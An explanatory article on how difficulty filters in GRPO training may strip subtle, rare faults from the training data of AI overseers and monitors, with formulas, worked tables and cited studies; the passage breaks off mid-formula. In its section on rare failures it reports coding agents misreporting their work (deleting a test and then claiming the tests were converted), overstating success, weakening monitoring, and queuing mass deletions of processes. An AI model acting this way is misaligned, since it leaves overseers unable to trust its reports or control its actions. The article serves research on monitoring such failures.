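# How filtering training data to intermediate difficulty affects the detection of rare failures

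## What is an overseer, and what is a difficulty filter?

An overseer is a model or person that checks the output of another system, called the watched model, for faults. Developers of large language models have several names for overseers, including judge, critic, verifier, reward model and monitor. A difficulty filter is a rule that keeps or drops training examples based on how often the model being trained gets them right. Most filters drop the easiest and hardest examples, because common reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from examples the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Developers designed these filters mainly for models that solve math and programming problems. The filters' effect on overseers is less clear, because an overseer's most important task is often to catch failures that are rare or hard to see.

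### What overseers do

Some overseers select answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several candidate answers to a question and a judge picks one. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, trained a small judge to do this for programming problems. Random picks solved 76.0% of their 131 test problems, and the judge's picks solved 84.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 87.0%, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate.

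Other overseers supply the reward in training. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of output that earned a high reward more likely, so a fault that the overseer fails to penalise can become more common. A program can check the answer to a sum, but developers use a judge for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a letter is helpful. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Training against it improved the main model's mathematics and instruction following. However, on tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead.

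Monitors flag bad conduct. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks dangerous commands before they run. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal agents, starting with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally human staff. Missing a dangerous command can do more harm than a wrong answer, since some commands cannot be undone.

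### How an overseer learns

One training item for an overseer consists of an output to judge and a label, which is the verdict on record as correct. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, give the usual set-up for a judge that compares two responses. The judge reads a request and both responses, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict *c*. If *c\** is the label, the reward is

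R = 1 if *c* = *c\**, and 0 otherwise.

They call this the dominant way to train such judges. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason gets the same reward of 1 as a judge that found the actual fault.

The loop is much the same when the overseer inspects a single output. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to inspect mathematical solutions one step at a time. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and answers "Positive" or "Negative". It earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label. Labels can come from people, from unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), or from estimates. Xiong and colleagues used estimates, which can be wrong. They had the watched model finish the solution 16 times from a given point and counted how often it reached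 the right answer.

In an invented item, a function should add up the first *n* numbers in a list, but its loop stops one number short, so the label is "faulty". During training the overseer judges this function eight times. Each attempt is called a rollout, and rollouts differ because a language model samples its words partly at random. In six rollouts the overseer traces the loop, finds the missing number and answers "faulty", which receives a reward of 1. In the other two it checks the variable names, finds no problem and answers "sound", which receives 0. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that receive the reward, here 6/8 or 0.75.

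Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each rollout against the others on the same item. With six verdicts right and two wrong, the scores differ, and the overseer can learn from the difference. If all eight verdicts were "faulty", or all eight "sound", every rollout would match the group's average and the overseer would learn nothing from the item. This is called a zero-variance group. *LEEPS* (2026) labels the item behind such a group trivial, but only "at that training step", and applies the label both to items the model always fails and to items it has mastered. The same function might produce mixed verdicts a thousand steps later.

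Eight rollouts give an estimate of the true pass rate. An overseer with a one-in-ten chance of judging an item correctly will get all eight rollouts wrong about 43% of the time, making a hard item look impossible.

It also matters whose pass rate the developers measure. Before training their judge, Xiong and colleagues dropped the mathematics problems that the watched model had solved in all or none of its 16 attempts. That rule selects problems by how hard they are to solve, which is different from how hard the resulting solutions are to judge. From here on, "pass rate" for an overseer refers to the difficulty of judging.

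### Where a filter can act

Offline filtering runs once, before reinforcement learning begins. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, describes one example. The developers had the model, as it was just before reinforcement learning, answer each prompt several times, then removed every prompt with an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also tried measuring difficulty with a larger outside model. With either model, the measurements become outdated as training proceeds. A prompt that was too hard at the start may become solvable halfway through, but by then it is no longer in the data. Some developers reduce this problem by periodically measuring the whole training set again with the current model, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026)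 notes in its review of earlier methods.

Online filtering happens at every training step, on fresh rollouts. Bae and colleagues at NAVER used it on top of the offline filter, removing from each batch any prompt whose rollouts were all correct or all incorrect. They also tested narrower bands, such as keeping only prompts with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and drew more prompts until the batch was full again. Rejected prompts stay in the pool and can be tried again later, since the procedure starts with the prompts it has tried least often. The drawback is that online filtering uses compute to generate rollouts that are then thrown away. Both *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* and *LEEPS* try to avoid this by predicting which prompts are worth a rollout before generating any.

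The NAVER team and Bae and colleagues were training problem-solvers, but the same procedure can also be used to train an overseer. It needs several rollouts per item and a reward for each rollout, and an overseer's training produces both.

The remaining difficulty filter is in the supervised stage that many judges go through before reinforcement learning, where they learn to imitate written examples of good judging. Developers often produce these examples by rejection sampling, which means having a model judge many items and keeping only the reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. They seldom describe this as a difficulty filter, so it is easy to overlook. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses rejection sampling. In *JudgePanel* (2026), a simulated panel of evaluators discusses each item, and the developers kept only the roughly 8,700 discussions whose final verdict matched the label.

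Unlike the usual offline and online filters, rejection sampling removes only the hardest items, those on which the model or panel never reached the right verdict. Easy items remain because correct verdicts on them are plentiful. If a panel never recognised some type of fault, the judge trained on its discussions would start reinforcement learning without a worked example of that fault.

### Measuring what an overseer catches

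Four quantities describe how well an overseer detects failures and how common the failures are. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a fault.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound outputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of real failures that the overseer flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
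- The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that contain the failure: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Overall accuracy is misleading when prevalence is low. The overseer in the table gives the correct verdict on 98.8% of outputs, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.0% and catch no failures. The same problem arises in training. Xiong and colleagues found that one of their labelling rules labelled 70.2% of steps "correct", and in early experiments a judge could get a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time. They discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. Prevalence in a training set is therefore partly the developer's choice, and it can differ greatly from prevalence in use.

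An overseer can also have high recall while missing every fault of one type. Suppose 95 of the 100 faulty outputs above contain one type of bug and the other five leak a password. An overseer that catches 80 of the bugs and none of the leaks still has a recall of 80%. A comparison of overseers trained with and without a filter would therefore need to report recall for each failure type.

Published reports rarely give all four quantities for one stream of outputs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic gathered the 52 actions separately from the ordinary traffic, so these figures cannot show how common such actions are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of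 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, estimates prevalence. A model-based judge flagged severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset, and severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. These rates include any false alarms by the judge and omit any cases it missed.

### Rare failures and subtle failures

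A rare failure belongs to a type that makes up a small share of all outputs. A subtle failure is one the overseer seldom recognises when shown it. Either property can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

| | Obvious to the overseer | Subtle to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Code that does not compile | A loop that stops one item too early |
| Rare | A deletion command that removes hundreds of processors from running jobs | A report of finished work that leaves out a deleted test |

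Both examples in the bottom row come from real sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training runs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Zhang describes an agent that was asked to update a set of tests. When it could not convert one of them, it deleted that test and then announced that the tests had been converted. The summary looked honest, and only a comparison with the earlier steps would have exposed the false claim.

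How subtle a failure is depends on the overseer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By the definition above, most of these commands were obvious to the classifier but subtle to the testers, especially late in a session.

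A failure can be hard to spot even when the action is dramatic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or the overwritten history as dangerous but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission. A request to clean up a piece of work, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. A mass deletion can therefore belong in either column of the table, depending on whether the fault is in the command itself or in the missing consent.

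A difficulty filter works on the columns. It removes items that the overseer always or never judges correctly, however common or rare the failure is. The rows matter because they determine how many items are left afterwards. A training set may hold thousands of loop errors and only a handful of concealed deletions, so a rule that removes a few hundred loop errors could also remove every concealed deletion. Developers adopted the filter to save computing time, which may be reason enough to use it for problem-solvers. But it may leave an overseer with too little practice on the failures that matter most. No published experiment appears to have trained the same overseer with and without the filter and compared recall by failure type, so most of the evidence is indirect for now.

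## Why do training pipelines drop items that are always right or always wrong?

Developers drop items that are always right or always wrong mainly to save computing time, because their rollouts take as long as any others and provide no learning signal under GRPO. Many filters also remove items close to these extremes, because models learn slowly from them. In experiments with models trained to solve problems, keeping items of intermediate difficulty usually brought modest gains, although some studies found that models learned more from harder items.

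### How GRPO scores a rollout

For a group of rollouts on one item, let rᵢ be the reward of rollout i, m the mean reward in the group, and s the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

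When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on q, the pass rate within the group. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). In the earlier example of the faulty summing function, the overseer gave the right verdict in six of eight rollouts, so q is 0.75. Each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong verdict −1.73.

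If all eight verdicts are the same, every reward equals the mean, so every rᵢ − m is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then 0 for every rollout.

### Why the signal peaks at a pass rate of one half

For any rollout, there is some direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would make that rollout more likely. GRPO averages these directions over the group, weighting each by its advantage. Correct rollouts make up a share q of the group and each has a weight of √((1 − q)/q), which multiplies out to √(q(1 − q)). Wrong rollouts make up the remaining 1 − q, and their total weight has the same size with a minus sign. Leaving aside refinements such as limits on the size of an update, this gives

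average update = √(q(1 − q)) × (average direction of correct rollouts − average direction of wrong rollouts)

In a large group, the observed pass rate q is close to the item's true pass rate p, so the expected signal scales with √(p(1 − p)). This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = 0.5. Small groups weaken the signal further, because the answers to an item with an extreme pass rate are often all right or all wrong.

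| True pass rate p | √(p(1 − p)) | Chance that eight rollouts disagree | Average of √(q(1 − q)) over groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.03 |

Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.99 give the same figures as 0.1 and 0.01. An item with a pass rate of 0.01 gives a fifth of the peak signal in large groups, but only about an eighteenth with eight rollouts. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by s, so their signal scales with p(1 − p), which falls off more steeply as p approaches 0 or 1.

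The average is low because most groups on a very hard item contribute no training signal. But when one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, while each of the seven failures has −0.38. A single success can therefore change the model considerably, which helps if the reasoning was sound and hurts if the answer was a lucky guess.

A difficulty filter also ignores the second factor in the formula, the difference between the correct and wrong rollouts. Two items with a pass rate of 0.5 have equally large advantages, even though the overseer may be close to understanding the fault in one and guessing on the other.

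### The bound of Bae and colleagues

Bae and colleagues also favored items of intermediate difficulty, but used a different argument. They compared the starting model with the best model that training could produce, given a reward for correct answers and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. The best model's probabilities are the starting model's, with the probability of each correct answer multiplied by e^(1/β) and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one.

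They measured the gap between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an item with pass rate p, the gap is

D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

and their bound is

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is largest at p = 0.5, so Bae and colleagues conclude that items of intermediate difficulty offer the most learning. At p = 0 and p = 1 the gap is zero, so the starting model is formally optimal. For an item that the model always fails, this only means that rescaling its answer probabilities cannot raise the probability of an answer it never gives. An overseer that always misses a certain fault would therefore also count as formally optimal on that fault.

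The inequality does not hold exactly as printed. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the gap is 0.120, but the bound requires at least 0.125. The variance is only the leading term of a series. Bae and colleagues include an error term in a later, more general version. The approximation is good when β is large, but training runs often use a small β, such as 0.04 or 0.001.

With β = 0.1, the exact gap is 4.3 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 6.7 at a pass rate of 0.1. By this measure, the model has more left to learn from the harder item, even though it learns less from each group of rollouts on it. The square-root formula is therefore a better argument for the filter, based on how fast the model learns.

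### How much filtering helped

Bae and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on math problems. They used 16 rollouts per problem and refilled each batch after filtering. The scores below are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Below 1 | 24.2 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
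| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Removing only the zero-variance groups added one point, and narrowing the band added up to about three more. (The band of 0.25 to 0.75 in the paper's diagram is an illustration; the experiments used the bands above.) Filters that cut only one end of the difficulty range did worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between reinforcing good answers and penalising bad ones. Chance may also play a part, because each extra problem solved on AIME, a difficult competition exam, raised the AIME score by 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.7.

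On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 39.6 without a filter to 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 band. The gain of up to 12% in the paper's abstract is measured on one benchmark, against the model before reinforcement learning. That model scored 34.9, GRPO without a filter scored 42.2, and GRPO with the filter scored 47.0.

With the narrowest band, 0.4 to 0.6, training overtook the best result of unfiltered GRPO in less than half as many steps. However, this band rejected so many problems that filling each batch took far more rollouts, and training took longer overall. Filtering once, before reinforcement learning, was less effective. Using the 3B model itself to measure difficulty gave an average of 26.3, the same as without a filter, while using a larger model gave 28.4.

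Removing zero-variance groups may help even when the batch isn't refilled. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and removed these groups without replacing them. The filtered model improved steadily on AIME 2024, while the unfiltered model's scores fluctuated even though its training reward kept rising. They suggest that zero-variance groups dilute the useful ones. If half the groups in a batch contribute zero, the average update is half as large, and the reduction varies from batch to batch.

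The waste grows as models improve. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 math problems from widely used training sets and gave each to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, eight times. The model answered only 12.2% of the problems correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It failed 6.3% every time and solved the rest, about four-fifths, every time. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 61.2 before training. Training on the full collection raised that average by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

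In a more controlled comparison, Lu and colleagues also drew a sample of 6,922 problems with the same distribution of difficulty as the full collection. They trained one model on the whole sample and another on only the 862 problems in it with mixed results. The model trained on the smaller set performed better.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found smaller gains on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Three models trained either on all the problems or only on those they had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The restricted set raised their average scores by 0.45, 0.96 and 0.48 points. The gains may have been smaller because MATH suited these models better than the collection Lu and colleagues used, leaving the filter less to remove.

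### Thresholds in published recipes

The mildest rule removes only zero-variance groups, in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO, a widely used training recipe from 2025, applies this rule at every step and then refills the batch, a procedure called dynamic sampling. An item with one success in eight attempts stays in the batch.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, filtered once, before training, and used two models to do it. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one from the later Qwen3 series each tried every item 16 times. Cheng and colleagues dropped an item if

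- the weak model solved it at least 15 times out of 16,
- the strong model never solved it, or
- the weak model solved it more often than the strong one.

They treated the last two patterns as likely signs of a wrong label or an unsuitable question. An item that the weak model always failed could stay if the strong model sometimes solved it. This keeps difficult material that a filter based only on the weak model would discard.

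Their rules were stricter in some subjects. In science, where they trusted the data and the automatic checker less, they kept an item only if the strong model's pass rate was at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's. That reduced the science set from 31,700 items to 3,600. Across all six subjects, the filter cut the collection from 209,600 items to 91,900.

Su and colleagues had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, attempt each programming problem 16 times and kept the problems with an estimated pass rate above 0.5, mainly to avoid faulty test cases. They kept a math problem only if most of the 16 answers passed an automatic check. Such rules remove hard problems even if the smaller model being trained could have learned from them.

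These thresholds are hard to compare because a pass rate depends on the model and on settings such as the response limit. On a subset that excluded most of the easiest problems, Lu and colleagues found that switching to another model moved 32.3% of problems between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". On the same subset, raising the response limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many apparent failures were answers cut off by the lower limit.

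### When harder items taught more

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which tenth of a training set is best to train on. They ranked problems by how often the model solved them before training, then trained separate models on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median, and a random tenth. The table gives the gains in percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

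| Model | Easiest | Median | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for every model, and training on the median tenth worked worse than training on a random tenth. In a related experiment, Pikus and colleagues split the problems at a pass rate of 0.25. On GSM8K, all three models they tried did better when trained on the problems below 0.25 than on those above it. A filter that measured pass rates once before training and kept only problems between 0.25 and 0.75 would have removed the more useful group.

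The results are still compatible with the GRPO formula. Pikus and colleagues counted how often groups of rollouts contained both successes and failures during training. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34.1% of steps with the hardest problems, 24.5% with the median ones and only 3.7% with the easiest. The hard problems had low pass rates at the start, but they began to produce mixed outcomes as the model improved and kept doing so for longer. The easier ones soon became zero-variance items. Only an online filter can adjust to these changes during training.

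The finding may not hold more broadly. GSM8K is easy for models of this kind, so even its hardest problems are within their reach. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it started at 61% or lower, and some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower, the gap between training on the hardest tenth and the easiest tenth was smaller, at about four points. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest tenth improved on a more difficult exam, but that exam had 15 questions and the model gained only one.

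Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, found the opposite in a visual task. Their model takes a photo and a description of what a person wants to do, and draws a box around a suitable object. Training on a random sample brought its accuracy to 64.5%. Training only on items that the model had failed, a strategy from earlier work on reasoning, left it at about 61%, no better than before reinforcement learning. Selecting items where the model's box was almost accurate enough also did slightly worse than random selection.

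Sun and colleagues found that favouring items of middling difficulty, with about four failures in eight attempts, gave accuracy 0.9 points higher than random selection. Their final method, which excluded items with eight failures and drew most of the rest from the middle range, did best. The study is therefore evidence against concentrating on failures, at least in this task, and supports the intermediate filter.

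Cheng and colleagues report that difficulty filtering improved performance in the subject the model trained on but harmed its transfer to other subjects. An overseer also has to handle cases unlike its training data, so a gain on familiar tests may not carry over to unfamiliar failures. No one appears to have tested this with overseers.

### What happens when the items stay in

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* directly tests zero-variance items. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt MATH problems 512 times each and collected 190 problems that it always solved or always failed. This standard is strict because a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 would fail all 512 attempts only about 0.6% of the time.

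They then trained the model on these 190 problems alone. The advantages vanished, as the formula predicts, so the model learned nothing from the problems. The only remaining training signal was the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point.

In an ordinary mixed training set, the KL penalty on zero-variance items could therefore weakly hold the model close to its reference model. This might help an overseer keep its correct verdicts on faults it already recognises, but it would equally preserve its wrong verdicts on faults it always misses. Some recipes, including that of Su and colleagues, have no KL penalty, so zero-variance items only dilute the batch.

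Items that only look impossible can do more damage. In the same study, the researchers trained three models only on problems that each model had failed in all eight attempts, and average scores dropped by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. Some rollouts earned a reward during training, but often for the wrong reason.

In one case, the model gave the correct answer to a geometry problem without showing any working. When the researchers trained on that problem alone, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and accuracy on a test set of 500 MATH problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. GRPO gives a large advantage to the only correct answer in a group, regardless of how the model reached it. An overseer that chooses between "faulty" and "sound" is much more likely to guess right than a model that has to produce a number.

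### Getting a signal from zero-variance items

Several methods change the training to make these items useful. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-ZVP, which rewards the rollouts in an all-correct group and penalises those in an all-wrong group, even though neither group has a mix of results to compare. It adjusts the strength of the feedback for each token according to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at that point. Groups with mixed results go through ordinary GRPO. The paper reports that RL-ZVP achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO over six math benchmarks, in tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

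Penalising a wrong answer to a math problem gives a model little information about the right one, because so many other answers are possible. When an overseer has only two possible verdicts, penalising the wrong one makes the right one more likely. RL-ZVP might therefore work better for overseers than for problem-solvers on items they always get wrong, though the published tests cover only mathematics.

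*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) introduces ERPO, a method that tries to restore differences in outcome among a prompt's rollouts. It adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, based on the prompt's history. More varied rollouts may include a rare success on a hard prompt or a rare mistake on an easy one. ERPO improved average accuracy on several math benchmarks. *EchoRL* deals only with groups in which every rollout succeeded, and selects passages from them for further training.

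Another option is to use a finer reward. Su and colleagues gave programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed, so a program that passed four of 16 tests earned 0.25 instead of zero. Rollouts that would all have scored zero could then receive different scores. Their model scored 61.0 on a programming benchmark when trained with partial credit and 59.2 when trained without it.

With extra help, a model can also solve some problems that it otherwise always fails. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that their model had failed in every attempt and showed it one worked example of a simpler, related problem each time. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. A filter based on its unaided pass rate would have removed all 98 problems, including the 78 it could solve with help.

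## Which failures would the filter remove from an overseer's training?

A difficulty filter mainly removes the failures that an overseer almost always misses and those it almost always catches. With eight rollouts per item, it drops a fault that the overseer recognises once in a hundred attempts about 92% of the time. Under GRPO, however, a group whose rollouts all get the same result contributes no learning signal at that step, even if it stays in the batch. The filter therefore does additional harm only if it removes items permanently, also rejects groups with mixed results, or removes data from a kind of training that could have used it.

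### The chance that an item survives

Let p be the overseer's true pass rate on an item and K the number of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The item survives a zero-variance filter in every other case, so its chance of survival is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression for the chance that an item gives GRPO a non-zero update. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its complement and calls the result "gradient-signal collapse".

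If an overseer has a 1% chance of judging an item correctly (p = 0.01) and gives eight verdicts on it (K = 8), the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. The filter therefore keeps the item 7.7% of the time. A stricter rule that keeps only items with two to six correct verdicts out of eight would keep it even less often, because one correct verdict would no longer be enough.

| True pass rate | Mixed results in 8 rollouts | 2 to 6 correct out of 8 | Mixed results in 64 rollouts |
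|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.27% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 5.7% | 96% |

More rollouts make an item more likely to show both passes and failures, but the chance rises slowly when passes are rare. Li and colleagues calculate that an item with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 100 rollouts on average to show both, and 229 for a 90% chance of showing both.

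A pass rate near zero usually means that the overseer is consistently wrong, not just unsure. A judge that compares two responses and detects no difference between them may pick at random, which gives a pass rate of 0.5, so the filter will almost certainly keep the item. A monitor that inspects a single output and detects no fault will normally answer "sound", so its pass rate is close to zero on outputs with faults it cannot detect. The filter is therefore more likely to remove subtle faults from a monitor's training data than from that of a judge that compares responses.

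Judges that compare two answers are also consistently wrong on some items. Qin and colleagues had an untrained judge with 8 billion parameters compare pairs of programs eight times each. On hard problems, its eight choices were either all right or all wrong in roughly 43% to 45% of cases, and all right in 30.9%. It must therefore have been wrong all eight times on about one hard item in eight. Random guessing would be wrong all eight times on one item in 256.

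### A worked example

Suppose a training pool contains 10,000 items. Half are sound outputs, which the overseer judges correctly 95% of the time. Another 4,800 contain common faults that it catches 60% of the time, and the remaining 200 contain subtle faults that it catches 1% of the time. The table gives the expected number of items left after one pass of each filter.

| | Before filtering | Mixed results in 8 | 2 to 6 correct out of 8 | Mixed results in 64 |
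|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 5,000 | 1,683 | 286 | 4,812 |
| Common faults | 4,800 | 4,716 | 4,249 | 4,800 |
| Subtle faults | 200 | 15 | 0.5 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,415 | 4,535 | 9,707 |
| Share of subtle faults | 2% | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.98% |

The mildest filter leaves about 15 subtle faults among about 6,400 items, so their share falls from 2% to 0.24%. The stricter filter has a 58% chance of removing every subtle fault.

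The number of examples left after filtering depends on how many the pool had at the start. If the pool held 2,000 subtle faults, about 155 would survive. But a fault type with five examples, each with a pass rate of 0.01, would lose all five about two times in three.

The result is sensitive to the assumed pass rate of 0.01. At that rate, the overseer flags only 1% of the subtly faulty outputs, while it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That could happen if the watched model had polished its work to hide the fault. An overseer that simply could not detect the fault would flag faulty outputs about as often as sound ones, or 5% of the time. About 67 of the 200 would then remain after filtering, and their share would fall only to 1.0%. However, training on those groups would reward flags that had nothing to do with the fault.

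It is less clear how much a share of 0.24% limits learning. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) shows that when a dataset is strongly imbalanced, gradient descent on all of it stays close to the path it would take on the majority alone. By that reasoning, 15 subtle faults would have little influence. But an overseer might learn from the common bugs to trace loops carefully, and then catch a subtle bug the same way. Whether skills transfer like this between fault types can't be inferred from the size of the share and would have to be tested.

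### Why dropping these items may cost nothing

A strong reply to this argument is that a zero-variance group contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so removing it doesn't change the rest of the update. In the example, only about 15 of the subtle faults would produce a learning signal in a given pass, with or without a filter. GRPO and its eight rollouts cause the fall from 2% to 0.24%, and the filter only makes it visible.

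When each group is weighted by the square-root formula for signal strength, the subtle faults provide about 0.19% of the total signal, again with or without the filter.

Refilling the batch can even give the overseer more practice on subtle faults per update. An unfiltered batch of 256 items from this pool would contain about 164 groups with mixed results, of which 0.4 on average would be subtle faults. A filtered and refilled batch would contain 256 mixed groups, of which 0.6 on average would be subtle faults, but filling it would take more rollouts.

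*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of an item's GRPO update cannot exceed a constant times the spread of rewards within its group, plus a term from the KL penalty. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an item's results are mixed, GRPO follows a rescaled version of the ideal gradient for that item. When all the rewards in a group are the same, the KL penalty still acts, but it only holds the model near its starting point.

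*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the reply: removing zero-variance groups multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by 1/(1 − p^(K−1)) and that of wrong responses by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)). At p = 0.01 and K = 8, the factors are 1.0 and 14.7. Gan and colleagues conclude that the filter makes the model avoid wrong answers on hard items instead of building on the few right ones.

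The theorem is correct, but it compares averages over two different sets of responses. Without the filter, the average penalty for wrong responses includes many zeros from groups in which every response was wrong. The filter removes those groups, so the average rises, but the total penalty on wrong responses in the remaining groups stays the same.

Gan and colleagues also tested a remedy that doubles the advantage of correct responses on hard math problems. It beat the other methods they tried by about 5% in average accuracy. This result supports giving rare successes more weight, but it does not show that the filter caused the weakness.

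Direct comparisons of training with and without filters are consistent with the reply, though they involve problem-solvers rather than overseers. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), GRPO averaged 71.2% over four benchmarks without a zero-variance filter and 70.6% with one. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two definitions of difficulty, which removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to establish that they were equally good.

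An overseer's average accuracy could also hide a serious loss. In the pool above, a fall of 50 percentage points in recall on subtle faults would lower average accuracy by only one percentage point.

### An overseer that never reports a fault

In the limiting case, the overseer answers "no fault" to everything. Its pass rate is 0 on every faulty item and 1 on every sound item, so all the results within a group are the same. GRPO cannot correct this overseer, with or without a filter. A filter that refills its batches would reject every group and never fill a batch.

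This problem goes beyond GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for an input x,

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

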